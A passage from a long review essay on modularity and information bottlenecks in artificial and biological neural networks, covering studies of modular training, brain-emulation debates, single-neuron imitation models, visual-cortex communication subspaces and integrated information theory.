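These figures may be mostly estimation error, as MadHatter recognised. The estimates assume that the activations are jointly Gaussian, and they shrank as the amount of data grew, though they seemed to level off above zero. With 10,000 samples, this method would give about 46 bits of shared information for two unrelated sets of 768 numbers, the width of this model. The comparison also doesn't show how much information the parts of the untrained network share.

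Wentworth replied that what matters is how variation is distributed across directions in activation space. If a few directions dominate, most activations repeat the same few messages, so there are few channels. If the variation is instead split among many medium-sized directions, each spread over part of the network, modules are scarce. MadHatter had found a few dominant directions but took them as a sign that every path was open and the signals merely pointed the same way on average. Wentworth then proposed the table of derivatives described earlier, which gave a mixed result.

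MadHatter also raised the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that an untrained network already contains a small subnetwork close to a good solution and that training mostly clears away the rest. Training would then close channels instead of opening them. Wentworth answered that a subnetwork is very different from an information channel. MadHatter then asked what a channel was. The question is fair, because the hypothesis about channels is hard to test without a definition.

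Lucius Bushnaq raised a different objection, which would matter even if untrained networks were quiet. Artificial networks connect to the world in very few places. In a transformer or a fully connected network, the input neurons are all next to one another in the wiring, and changing two parameters can bring any two inputs together. The only other point of contact is the output. Information therefore has hardly any long internal distance to cross, so there is little reason to expect long-range channels that mirror the world. The one prominent exception Bushnaq gave was convolutional networks, where distant pixels come together only after several layers. He thought brains might also have few nerves to the rest of the nervous system compared with their internal connections, but asked neuroscientists to correct him.

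Wentworth did not reply to Bushnaq in the discussion. The objection seems strong against the claim that internal summaries match external ones. It is weaker against the simpler claim that training has to use parameters for each channel, though two parameters are very few.

### Squeezing commands through a narrow layer

The fruit fly has the kind of narrow connection that Bushnaq had in mind. About 300 pairs of neurons carry commands from its brain to its nerve cord, and they form groups that serve different parts of the motor system. *Bottlenecks, Modularity, and the Neural Control of Behavior* (Nande, Dubinkina and colleagues, 2022) models this connection with a network that has to produce 100 behaviours. Each behaviour switches on 10 of 100 motor neurons, and all commands pass through one hidden layer.

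When the motor neurons for each behaviour were random, the hidden layer needed about 35 neurons to get 98 percent of the behaviours right. When the behaviours and motor neurons formed five separate groups, 13 were enough, and the learned weights became modular too. A small overlap between the groups raised the number to 30. So a narrow layer favours modular commands, but here the modules came from the task the researchers set. The number of neurons also overstates how much information must get through, since seven on/off neurons have enough states to label all 100 behaviours, although training did not find such a compact code.

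### Two halves joined by a few links

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested more directly whether sparse wiring divides the work between parts of a network. They built networks from two halves, each with 25 densely connected neurons, and varied the number of links between them. Each half received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to identify one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if only one was odd. In principle, each half could recognise its own digit and receive just 1 bit from the other half, indicating whether the other digit was odd.

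They measured in three ways how strongly each half specialised in its own digit:

- Probing: they trained a new network to read each digit from the activity of one half.
- Ablation: they trained a new network to read the digits from both halves, then silenced one half and recorded how much accuracy fell for each digit.
- Correlation: they measured how similar a half's activity stayed when one digit was fixed and the other varied.

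Each measure runs from 0 (no link between a half and a digit) to 1, and specialisation is the difference between a half's values for the two digits. Suppose a probe on one half identifies that half's own digit with 95 percent accuracy and the other digit with 55 percent. Guessing is right 10 percent of the time, so rescaling the accuracies to put guessing at 0 gives values of 0.94 and 0.50. If the other half has the same accuracies with the digits swapped, the network's specialisation is 0.44.

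If p is the fraction of possible links between the halves that exist, the Newman–Girvan modularity of the wiring is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

Q is 0 when every link exists and 0.5 when none does. Béna and Goodman call networks with Q above 0.4 very modular, and reaching that level requires removing at least 89 percent of the links. Specialisation was still weak there, and all three measures rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. At a Q of 0.49, only 1 percent of the links are left, or about 6 of the 625 in each direction.

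The wiring can therefore look highly modular even when each half contains a lot of information about the other's digit. At a Q of 0.4, about 69 links still run each way, which is plenty to carry more than the one necessary bit, and nothing in the training discourages this. Accuracy also rose with the number of links.

Other conditions mattered as much as the links. If the two digits were often the same, the halves specialised less, because knowing one digit helped to predict the other. If both halves saw both digits, the number of neurons became the main factor, and specialisation appeared when a half was too small to recognise two digits alone. Forcing the output through a layer of five neurons increased specialisation. When the halves had separate outputs and the more confident output was used, one half often produced all the answers and learned both digits. Béna and Goodman point out that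 this is also a division of labour, although their measures don't detect it.

Specialisation also changed while a network was running. With many links between the halves, specialisation collapsed as soon as they began to communicate. When the digits appeared at different times, a half that had not yet received its own digit started to represent the other half's digit. A summary fitted to such a network at one time step could be inadequate at the next.

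The networks were tiny and the task was simple, and Béna and Goodman note that Q may not be the best measure of structure. But the task was also unusually easy to divide, so if sparse wiring doesn't produce specialists there, it seems unwise to infer specialists from a brain's wiring.

### Penalising the links between clusters

Instead of removing links in advance, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, trained networks to weaken them. They divided the neurons on either side of a weight matrix into k clusters and defined clusterability as

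C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights).

A random division into k equal clusters gives a C of about 1/k. For a network trained in the usual way on small photographs, their search found a division into two clusters with a C of only 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. They then added a reward for high C to the training objective. They arbitrarily chose four clusters of equal size and let training arrange the network's functions around them.

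They applied this to networks that recognise digits and photographs, a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo a fixed number, and three language models (GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma). The one-layer transformer still solved its task completely with all its components fully clustered. The paper's conclusion reports no loss of overall performance, but the modular Gemma did worse than the ordinary one on chemistry questions.

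The clusters did not become more specialised. In the photograph network, a single cluster was often enough to recognise a class, such as ships or trucks, but this was also true without the penalty. Gemma's clusters showed hardly any specialisation by type of chemistry question in either version. However, the penalty did make the photograph network's circuits smaller. Without it, the circuit for a class had on average 61 percent more parameters. The links between clusters made up only 0.37 percent of the parameters, so their removal can't explain the difference. The penalty must have changed how the network's computation is organised, which could help an analyst even if no cluster has a recognisable function.

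In the language models, the penalty covered only the matrices that lead into and out of certain layers. The attention heads could still mix information from all the clusters, so the separation lasted for only one layer, which is a weak form of modularity.

### Making parts compete

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, compared this penalty with a different method. They divided a layer into four modules and, for each image, let only the most strongly activated module pass on its output. They also added a term to the training objective, computed without class labels, that favours a clear winner for each image and equal use of the modules over many images. This amounts to increasing the mutual information between the image and the choice of module.

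The table shows their results for one layer of a network that sorts images into 100 classes. The last column compares the accuracy lost, when a module is disabled, on the classes that mostly activate it and on other classes.

| Training | Accuracy | Information the most active module gives about the class | Extra loss on its own classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.05 bits | 10.6 points |
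| Penalty on links between clusters | 57.7% | 0.07 bits | 21.9 points |
| Competition | 57.8% | 0.94 bits | 11.0 points |

With four modules, the information could be at most 2 bits. Competition reached nearly half that and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The penalty lowered accuracy by about the same amount but produced almost no specialisation by this measure. On a second set of images, neither method reduced accuracy.

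Competition looks less effective on the damage test. In this layer, the extra loss is hardly larger than for arbitrary blocks of an ordinary network, although in the next layer it is 18.2 points compared with 6.8. The large figure for the penalty is also hard to interpret, because a few of its modules accounted for most of the classes. So knowing which module responds to dogs doesn't show how much the network depends on that module to recognise them.

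Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version with the same extra term but with all the modules active. The strongest module still indicated the class, but the network performed poorly when they switched off the others, because the modules had come to depend on one another. Only training with a single active module produced modules that could work alone, and such modules have nothing to exchange within the layer.

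### Penalising shared information itself

The most direct approach is to put mutual information into the training objective. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti, 2025) did this for the two halves of a recurrent network. A second network estimated how much information the halves shared by learning to tell real pairs of states from shuffled ones. The main network was trained to perform its task while keeping that estimate low.

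In one task, the network had to remember two independent bits, each of which could change when a pulse arrived. All 20 networks trained with the penalty and all 20 trained without it succeeded, and their average errors did not differ significantly. With the penalty, each half usually specialized in one bit. A score from 0 to 1 measured how differently the halves' activity correlated with the two outputs. It averaged 0.62 with the penalty and 0.07 without it. The division appeared in the activity before it appeared in the weights.

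In 10 of the 20 networks, however, the weights never formed clear modules. In one such network that Tomoda and colleagues examined, one half performed the whole task while the other produced little but noise. Two halves share no information if one of them is idle, so the penalty can be low even when the task isn't divided between them.

The method also suited this task because the two bits were independent. The duck counter and the shadow counter described earlier would share information even if no signal passed between them, and the penalty could remove that shared information only by making their counts worse. Béna and Goodman's task requires the halves to share 1 bit, and a strong enough penalty would discourage that sharing too. A better objective for finding interfaces would penalise only the information each half gets from the other beyond what the task requires.

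### A shared workspace

In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021), Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues proposed an architecture that limits communication between modules by design. The modules communicate only through a small shared memory, which they compete to write to and can all read. The idea comes from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in which specialised processes in the brain compete to broadcast information. Goyal and colleagues argued that the memory's limited capacity encourages modules to specialise and helps them coordinate.

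The later paper *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* points out that a modular architecture guarantees that a network combines its modules' outputs, but not that the modules specialise. Its mathematical analysis of simple linear modules shows how difficult specialisation can be. Even specialised modules may not bring the expected benefits. Béna and Goodman cite several studies in which networks with specialised parts did not always recombine them to solve new problems.

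### Few links can still carry many bits

A bottleneck in the wiring guarantees a bottleneck in function only if it limits the number of bits. If the link between two halves of a network can carry at most 1 bit per step, neither half can receive more than 1 bit per step from the other, however the network is trained. Removing links or shrinking weights sets no such limit. A single noisy link whose signal is ten times as strong as its noise can carry 3.3 bits per step, enough to identify a digit in Béna and Goodman's task. Their networks ran for two to five steps, usually without added noise. Even when few links remained, they had enough capacity for the whole digit, so specialisation probably rose because an efficient code for a few links is hard to learn.

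Even a strict limit on bits doesn't determine what each side computes. If both halves see both digits and each is large enough to recognise them, they can do the same work twice and exchange nothing. An analyst could then ignore the link between them without having found two different functions. To get both a narrow channel and a division of labour, a designer also has to give the halves different inputs or too few neurons to do the whole task alone, and the task has to be divisible.

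## Can a brain cell or a brain region be replaced by a few numbers?

In 2011, the economist Robin Hanson and the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued about whether software could copy a human brain by modeling each of its cells (whole brain emulation). This is practical only if the models can leave out most of what happens inside a cell, so the argument was in effect about whether brain cells work well as black boxes.

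### Signals and everything else in the cell

Lee argued that one computer can emulate another because engineers wrote a specification that separates the details that matter from those a programmer can ignore. A brain has no specification, so every model of it depends on guesses about what to leave out. Lee expected small errors in those guesses to grow into large ones, as they do in weather forecasts.

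Hanson replied in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that a signal processor has to maintain a particular relation between its inputs and outputs. Every known signal processor has far more physical degrees of freedom than its signals do, and it would not work if those extra details kept disturbing the signals. Engineers or natural selection therefore had to shield the signals from most other physical details. Emulating a brain would then require only the signals in each part and the rule that turns inputs into outputs. The weather has no such shielding because it was not selected to process signals. Hanson allowed an exception for processors that use randomness, which they can draw from almost any physical detail.

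In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Lee answered that human engineers want systems they can reason about, while natural selection doesn't favour systems for being easy to analyse. Brains have therefore probably evolved at least some features that computers can't simulate efficiently.

The two arguments are compatible, because shielding reduces the number of variables that matter but doesn't make the rule connecting them simple. Almost none of what an encryption chip's atoms do affects its output, yet someone who sees only its inputs and outputs will struggle to work out the rule. Hanson gives a good reason to expect a short list of variables, but much less reason to expect a short rule.

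The economist Bryan Caplan complained on Econlib in 2012 that Hanson used "signal processor" so broadly that even a rock would count, which would make the argument empty. One commenter replied that a rock lacks a property engineers look for in signal processors, high input impedance with low output impedance. Roughly, such a device can read a signal without disturbing its source and pass on a result without the receiver disturbing it. A narrower definition like this one would give the argument content, but someone would then have to measure whether brain cells meet it.

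### Artificial ears, drugs and proteins

Hanson's main example was artificial ears, which 200,000 people had. The devices don't reproduce everything a natural ear does, but they work well enough for most practical purposes without simulating the ear's physics. Lee called the example inapt because engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals, and they built the device from that knowledge rather than by scanning and copying an ear. Nobody has a comparable description of what most brain regions are for.

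Artificial ears show that the rest of a brain can manage with a much reduced version of what one part normally sends. But their designers already knew the bottleneck's relevance variable, Y. Artificial ears also work at the edge of the nervous system, where the input is a sound that anybody can record.

Hanson's other evidence was that people can still do most jobs after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug, even one that interferes with the chemicals neurons use to signal to each other. Since Hanson wanted emulations that could replace human workers, a copy that performed like a mildly drugged person would be good enough. This is decent evidence that behaviour survives some disturbances, but a drug only changes how the cell's machinery operates, whereas a simplified model removes machinery. Larger doses of the same drugs can also stop people from functioning altogether, so signalling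 depends on the chemistry even if small changes in it do little harm.

Lee's best example was protein folding. Biologists know the sequence of many proteins and much of the relevant chemistry, but predicting a protein's folded shape is thought to be NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. Lee concluded that even the most powerful computers were unlikely to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein "within our lifetimes". Commenters objected that NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, which nature doesn't solve either.

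The commenters were right. In 2020, DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test with nearly the accuracy of laboratory measurements. It learned from known structures and the sequences of related proteins, without simulating the motion of every atom. Lee's example now shows that a natural system can have a usable shortcut even though nobody designed it to have one.

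AlphaFold's success doesn't vindicate Hanson's reply, however. Hanson had accepted that proteins were hard to predict and explained this by saying that folding, like the weather, isn't designed to process signals. Proteins turned out to be predictable anyway, so a system can be tractable without the kind of shielding Hanson described. AlphaFold also needed a large collection of sequences with known shapes. A model of a brain cell could be trained on examples in the same way, but a scan of a dead brain contains no recordings of what its cells did. Predicting the interactions among many proteins inside a living cell is also harder than predicting one protein's final shape, as Lee had thought.

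### The hope for a cut-off

Three years before Hanson and Lee's exchange, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) described the point at issue in *Whole Brain Emulation* as a testable assumption, which they called scale separation. If two aspects of a system differ by orders of magnitude in size, energy or speed, the larger or slower one may be insensitive to the details of the smaller or faster one. Logical operations in a computer are separated from electric currents in this way, so an emulator can work with bits without simulating the currents. A turbulent fluid has no such gap, so predicting its large-scale behavior requires modeling the small scales too.

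Scale separation is similar to Simon's near-decomposability, but it applies to levels of detail instead of neighbouring parts. Sandberg and Bostrom say whole brain emulation is feasible only if there is at least one level between atoms and the whole brain at which a complete description is enough to reproduce the brain's activity. They list eleven candidate levels, from abstract computational modules down to quantum interactions, four of which matter most here.

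| Level | What the model keeps |
|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | Connections, firing, and the changing state of synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites in each compartment |
| 7. Proteome | Also protein concentrations and gene expression |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, the consensus was that emulation would need a model between levels 4 and 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need levels 8 or 9, which include the structure and location of protein complexes. These were guesses by a small group of interested experts. Models further down the list require less understanding of each component but much more computing power.

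Sandberg and Bostrom had also anticipated Lee's worry about snowballing errors. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a copy would soon diverge from the original brain. But brains are noisy, so even the same brain would diverge from its earlier course if it were run twice from the same state. If a model's errors were smaller than this noise, its behavior would be practically indistinguishable from something the brain might have done. Similarly, a weather model that can't predict where it will rain next month can still simulate rain realistically.

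This answer works for errors that behave like noise. An error that always pushes in the same direction, such as a slightly wrong rule for strengthening synapses, can accumulate into behavior the brain would never have produced. Small causes can also matter in the short run. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, which is a reason not to average neurons together without checking.

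### Summarising the neighbours of one retinal neuron

Ramirez and Bialek (2021), in *Compression as a path to simplification*, applied the bottleneck directly to neurons. They analysed recordings of 160 retinal ganglion cells, which send the retina's output to the brain, responding to films of natural scenes. They divided the recordings into 20-millisecond windows and noted whether each neuron fired in each window. For each neuron, they asked how much detail about the other neurons' activity helped predict whether it fired.

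They started with the eight neurons that shared the most information with the chosen one. Eight neurons have 256 possible firing patterns, and 218 of these occurred in the example they show. An algorithm sorted the patterns into M groups so that knowing a pattern's group revealed as much as possible about the chosen neuron. This is the information bottleneck with a fixed number of groups and no randomness in how patterns are assigned to them. With 11 to 15 groups, the grouping kept all but a few percent of the available information, whichever neuron they chose.

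A more conventional model starts with each neighbour's separate effect, then adds terms for pairs, triples and so on. It needed 163 parameters, covering every combination of up to four neighbours, to do about as well as ten groups. The neighbours' influence could therefore be compressed even though it wasn't a simple sum of separate effects.

To include more neurons, Ramirez and Bialek summarised further groups of eight in the same way, then combined the summaries in pairs and compressed again. The number of values needed grew roughly linearly with the number of neighbours. Summarising 32 neighbours took 32 values, although 32 neurons have more than 4 billion possible patterns. If each neuron needs a table whose length is proportional to the number of its neighbours, describing all N neurons takes a number of parameters proportional to N². For 160 neurons that is roughly 25,000 parameters,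 while the number of possible patterns is about 10⁴⁸.

The straight line is based on three stages of compression, so extending it to thousands of neurons would be a large extrapolation. Predicting each neuron also requires a different summary. The study measured what neurons share within the same 20 milliseconds and did not intervene on them. The information a neuron shared with the others equalled the information it carried about the film, so much of that sharing could arise because the cells respond to the same scene, as with the duck and shadow counters. The result shows that the joint activity has a short description, but an analyst couldn't replace the 32 neighbours with it, because it contains no rule for what they will do next.

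### Imitating a single cortical neuron

Some standard models reduce a neuron to a few numbers. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which has one differential equation for the cell's voltage and a rule that makes the cell fire and reset when the voltage reaches a threshold. The Izhikevich model adds a recovery variable and has four parameters that can be adjusted to reproduce many firing patterns. Both models leave out the shape of the dendrites, the branches where a cell receives most of its input.

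In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained artificial networks to predict a neuron's output, millisecond by millisecond, from the spikes arriving at its synapses. For an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses, a network with a single hidden unit was enough. Ordinary fully connected networks failed to imitate a more realistic cell, a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, whose detailed simulation involves solving thousands of nonlinear equations. A network that scans its input over time succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels each.

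That network explained 94.6 percent of the variance in the cell's voltage. It also scored 0.991 at predicting spikes, which means that, given a random millisecond with a spike and a random one without, it would rate the first as more likely to contain a spike 99.1 percent of the time. Even with a score this high, false alarms can add up, because most milliseconds contain no spike. A false-alarm rate of 0.2 percent, for instance, would produce about two false spikes per second.

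The later journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers and attributes the difficulty mainly to NMDA receptors, whose response to a signal depends on the voltage nearby. When the researchers removed these receptors, a network with one hidden layer was enough. The receptors let neighbouring synapses affect one another, so a model can't simply add up the inputs.

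A model that imitates a cell may be large because it is badly suited to the job, not because the cell is complicated. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, designed a model that keeps a small set of slowly fading memories and updates them with a small network. They fitted it to the same simulated cell, which had 1,278 inputs.

| Model | Parameters needed for good spike prediction |
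|---|---|
| Time-scanning network of Beniaguev and colleagues | About 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 |
| Expressive leaky memory neuron | 53,000 |
| The same, with inputs first summed along branches | 8,000 |

The best model therefore needed over a thousand times fewer parameters than the original imitator. To predict accurately, it needed 10 to 20 memory units, plus a fading trace of recent input at each synapse. The memories had to last at least about 25 milliseconds. Because the model updates these memories itself, it comes close to a summary that can replace the inside of a subsystem, at least for this task.

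In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson bet that what most brain cells do for the brain is fairly simple. The numbers partly support this. Twenty memories are a tiny part of the cell's physical state, but the rule that connects the variables is fairly long, with 8,000 parameters, two thousand times as many as the Izhikevich model has.

All these models imitate a simulation of a rat cell, so they would miss anything the simulation left out. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) reports that simulated human cells from layers 2 and 3 are harder to imitate than the corresponding rat cells at every network depth tested. It attributes this to the human cells' larger, more complex dendrites and steeper NMDA responses.

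If single neurons are this capable, a model of a whole circuit might do better with fewer, more elaborate cells. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) tested this by building networks from leaky memory neurons and varying the number of neurons, the complexity of each and the number of connections. Increasing any one of the three improved performance at adding spoken digits and predicting text. With a fixed total budget, the best networks balanced the three instead of using as many minimal neurons as possible. This weakens the assumption that detail inside a neuron is mostly biological overhead, though it doesn't show that evolution struck the same balance.

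### What one visual area passes to the next

For whole regions, the best-known evidence comes from the visual cortex of macaques. In *Inter-area communication in the brain*, Semedo (2018) analysed simultaneous recordings from V1, the first cortical area to process visual signals, and V2, which receives much of its input from V1. He used the variation in V1's activity across repeated showings of the same image to predict the variation in V2's.

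A linear prediction gives each V2 neuron its own weighted sum of V1 activity. For 30 V2 neurons, there could be up to 30 different sums. Semedo used reduced-rank regression, which forces all of them to be mixtures of a few shared sums, or dimensions, and increased the number of dimensions until the prediction was as good as without the restriction. On average, 2.2 dimensions were enough, compared with 3.5 for predicting a matched group of neurons within V1.

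V2's own shared variations had about 5.0 dimensions, compared with 3.7 for the matched group in V1, so V2 was not simply less complicated. The largest variations in V1 were not the ones that best predicted V2, so a summary of V1's most prominent patterns would keep the wrong ones for predicting V2. Semedo called the predictive directions a communication subspace. Activity in the other directions can change without any effect on V2 that the model detects, which would let V1 compute something internally and pass on only the result.

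*Researchers Discover Information Bottlenecks Between Brain Areas* (Durham, 2019) described the subspace as an information bottleneck when the study appeared in the journal *Neuron*. The term fits loosely, because reduced-rank regression limits the number of dimensions, not the number of bits, and the quality of a summary is measured by its squared error. The closest version of the information bottleneck is the Gaussian one, where the best summary is also a few weighted sums.

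The number 2.2 is how many dimensions were needed to match the full linear model, not how many signals V2 needs from V1. The full model explained only about 15 percent of the variability in V2. Semedo's simulations showed that this low figure could result from random spiking in V2 or from recording only around a hundred of the many V1 neurons. Recording more neurons might reveal more dimensions. A curved relation can also look straight over a small range, so different images may use different dimensions.

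Later work supports the general finding but makes a fixed summary look less likely. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) reports that pairs of brain regions often communicate through a low-dimensional channel. In *Trial-by-trial inter-areal interactions in visual cortex*, Hidalgo, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2026) could predict activity in one visual area from another in mice and macaques even without visual stimulation, so a shared response to an image can't fully explain the link.

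Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022), in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, briefly silenced one visual area in mice while recording from another. The set of neurons affected by the silencing changed within about 100 milliseconds, and the pattern also depended on whether the image predicted a reward. A replacement for V1 would therefore need more than one set of two weighted sums. It would also need to receive signals back from V2, since Semedo found that V1 led V2 early in the response to an image and V2 led V1 later.

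A low-dimensional channel can arise from interactions between neurons, without a wire-like interface. In *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*, Pal, Rawat and colleagues (2026) modelled V1 and V2 mathematically, with each neuron's response divided by the activity of its neighbours. This suppresses weakly driven neurons, and a communication subspace emerges without being built into the model. Stronger feedback from V2 strengthened communication without changing the number of dimensions, but removing the division increased that number.

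### How many dimensions a region has

Semedo's figures come from small samples of neurons, which raises the worry that the dimensions multiply as recordings grow. Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, studied this for activity within regions of mouse cortex. They used the participation ratio, which counts dimensions by how evenly the variance is spread among them. For N neurons it equals

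D = N / [1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²)],

where m is the average covariance between neurons, s is how much the covariances differ from pair to pair, and v is how much the variances differ from neuron to neuron. All three are relative to the average variance. As N grows, D approaches 1/(m² + s²). If v is 1, m is 0 and s is 0.1, for example, 275 neurons have 58 dimensions, 10,000 neurons have 98, and no number of neurons has more than 100.

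In the mouse recordings, most of the effect came from s, meaning many weak correlations of different sizes. The estimated dimensionality levelled off by a few thousand neurons. Dahmen and colleagues extrapolated this from recordings of at most 520 visual neurons at once, but they checked the method on calcium imaging of up to 10,000 neurons in frontal cortex, where its estimates agreed well with direct measurements.

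The activity of a large region may be describable with far fewer numbers than the region has neurons. But the participation ratio gives little weight to directions with little variance, and those could be the ones another region responds to. This is a practical problem, since Semedo found that the largest activity patterns in V1 were not the most predictive of activity in V2.

### Simulating a brain from its wiring

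A connectome, a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses between them, lets researchers test how much simple cell models can predict when the wiring is right. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 125,000 neurons of an adult fruit fly's brain, using the leaky integrate-and-fire rule for every cell. When they activated the simulated neurons that sense sugar, the model correctly identified neurons that respond to taste and that real flies need to start feeding.

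In the same year, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled 64 cell types in the fly's motion-vision pathways. They took the wiring from a connectome and found the missing properties of cells and synapses by training the model to detect motion. The model's predictions agreed with measurements of neural activity from 26 earlier studies. This is close to the decent signal-processing model of each cell type that Hanson asked for, but the training relied on knowing what the pathway is for, as Lee said it would have to.

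Both results support scale separation at about level 4 for some behaviours of a small brain. They don't show that the same cell models would be adequate for a mammal's brain, where dendrites appear to do more of the computing.

### Seconds of behaviour and years of learning

Most of this evidence concerns fractions of a second. The retina study used 20-millisecond windows, Semedo counted spikes over 100 milliseconds, and the leaky memory neuron's memories lasted between 1 and 150 milliseconds by default. The strength of a synapse barely changes over such short periods, so a model can treat it as a fixed parameter, but a model that covers years has to predict it too.

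In the information bottleneck, the target Y changes with how far ahead the summary must predict. Suppose a chemical change at a synapse has no effect now but will make the synapse stronger tomorrow. It carries no information about the cell's output in the next second, so the best summary for predicting that output drops it, but a summary for predicting next week's output has to keep it. Even if the change had a small immediate effect, an average over ordinary seconds would give it little weight.

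A summary that includes learning is much longer. The simulated pyramidal cell had 1,278 input channels, so a model that lets each connection learn separately needs at least 1,278 changeable numbers, compared with about 20 memory units for the cell's immediate response. The model also needs the rule for changing them, which may depend on the proteins and gene expression that levels 4 to 6 leave out. A cell can also grow new synapses, so even the list of variables isn't fixed.

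Sandberg and Bostrom build this difference into their criteria for success. A "functional" emulation only has to produce basic brain activity, such as sleeping and waking states. A "species generic" emulation must also have the full human capacity to learn, which requires the right long-term dynamics. An emulation of a particular person must also keep most of that person's memories and skills. John Fiala, a workshop participant, thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual brain, but that level 6 or a more detailed one was probably necessary to include effects such as protein-level adaptation.

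Hanson's comparison with drugs looks weaker on this longer timescale. During an alcoholic blackout, a person may hold a conversation and walk home but form no lasting memory of either. An emulation with the same defect could pass a short behavioural test but still be unable to learn a new job, which would defeat Hanson's purpose of replacing human workers.

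## Does the criterion say where a mind begins and ends?

Even if a copy of a brain passed every test of behaviour and learning, we might still not know whether it experiences anything. The information bottleneck can't settle this question, because it counts the details of a subsystem's state only if they carry information about something outside the subsystem. Several theories of consciousness do use information to find the boundary of a mind, but their measures also include what a system's state reveals about the system itself.

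### The set that is hardest to cut

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced integrated information theory in 2004. It starts from properties that its supporters think every experience has, such as being a single whole with definite contents. They then look for physical systems whose causal power over themselves has matching properties.

*Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes how the current version of the theory locates a mind. An analyst takes a set of elements and calculates how much information its present state gives about its states one step earlier and one step later, treating all states as equally likely beforehand. The analyst then considers every way of dividing the set and finds the division that destroys the least of this information. The amount destroyed is roughly the set's system integrated information, φ_s. The set is a substrate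 of consciousness, or complex, if its φ_s is higher than that of every overlapping set. A second quantity, Φ, measures how much consciousness the complex has. Older versions of the theory used Φ for both purposes.

The four-node network of Kolchinsky and Rocha can illustrate the rule if the bits lost by cutting it stand in for φ_s. The whole network scores 0.50 bits, because the cut that loses the fewest bits, between nodes 1 and 2 and nodes 3 and 4, loses that many. Nodes 1 and 2 taken alone can be cut in only one way, which loses 1.00 bits, and the same is true of nodes 3 and 4. No other set of two or more nodes scores above 0.50. The network would therefore contain two small complexes instead of forming one large one. A search for the cut that loses the fewest bits always left the network whole, but this rule divides it because a large set with one weak link gets a low score.

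On this theory, a mind is a set of elements that cannot be divided without losing a lot of information. The exclusion rule, which bans overlap, applies to levels of detail as well as to borders. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) lists possible elements of a brain, from whole regions to neurons, molecules and quarks, and only the level that gives the highest φ_s counts.

### Black boxes and averages

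The finest level might seem certain to win, since every coarser description leaves something out. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018), in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, showed that it can lose. They grouped small elements into black boxes that meet four conditions:

- A box has at least one input, one output, and two or more states that an observer can read from its output.
- The elements inside are hidden, so they affect other boxes only through the output.
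- Every element inside contributes causally to the output.
- No element belongs to more than one box.

Averaging, or coarse-graining, treats the elements of a group as interchangeable. If a group consists of two on/off elements, an average can't distinguish the state where only the first is on from the state where only the second is on. A black box with the second element as its output distinguishes these two states, but not states that differ only in the first element. Averaging works best for similar, noisy elements, while black-boxing is better suited to something like a neuron, whose many kinds of molecules do specific jobs that an average would obscure.

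In their first example, three exclusive-or gates each take input from the other two. Signals take time to travel, so the model has a relay on each of the six connections, making nine elements, all of them off.

At this level, if a gate is off, its two incoming relays matched one step earlier and the relays it feeds will be off at the next step. A single relay's state doesn't constrain the next state of the gate it feeds, because that also depends on the gate's other relay. The two relays together determine the gate's next state, but they constrain the past no more than they do separately. Therefore only the three gates count as mechanisms, and what they constrain doesn't overlap. The least disruptive cut affects just one of them, and Φ is 0.25.

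We can now put each gate into a black box with its two incoming relays and look at the system every two steps. If two boxes are off, all three must have been in the same state before, and the third will be off next. Neither box implies this by itself. There are three such pairs, and each constrains the whole system, so any cut affects all of them. Φ rises to 1.875.

Marshall and colleagues expect black-boxing to help most in systems with "causal bottlenecks", where an element with few outputs feeds an element with few inputs. A search for modules would put boundaries at these bottlenecks, whereas black-boxing hides them inside the boxes so that the boxes themselves are tightly connected.

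A coarser description can have a higher or lower Φ. A network of 55 simple gates had a Φ of 0.453. Grouping the gates into 20 boxes lowered it to 0.080, but grouping them into five boxes, each computing the majority of three inputs, raised it to 2.333. Most other groupings gave zero.

The border can also exclude elements that strongly affect what a system does. In a model of the yeast cell cycle, one element triggers cell division but receives no feedback from the other eight, so every set that includes it has a Φ of zero.

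### Which groups count as units

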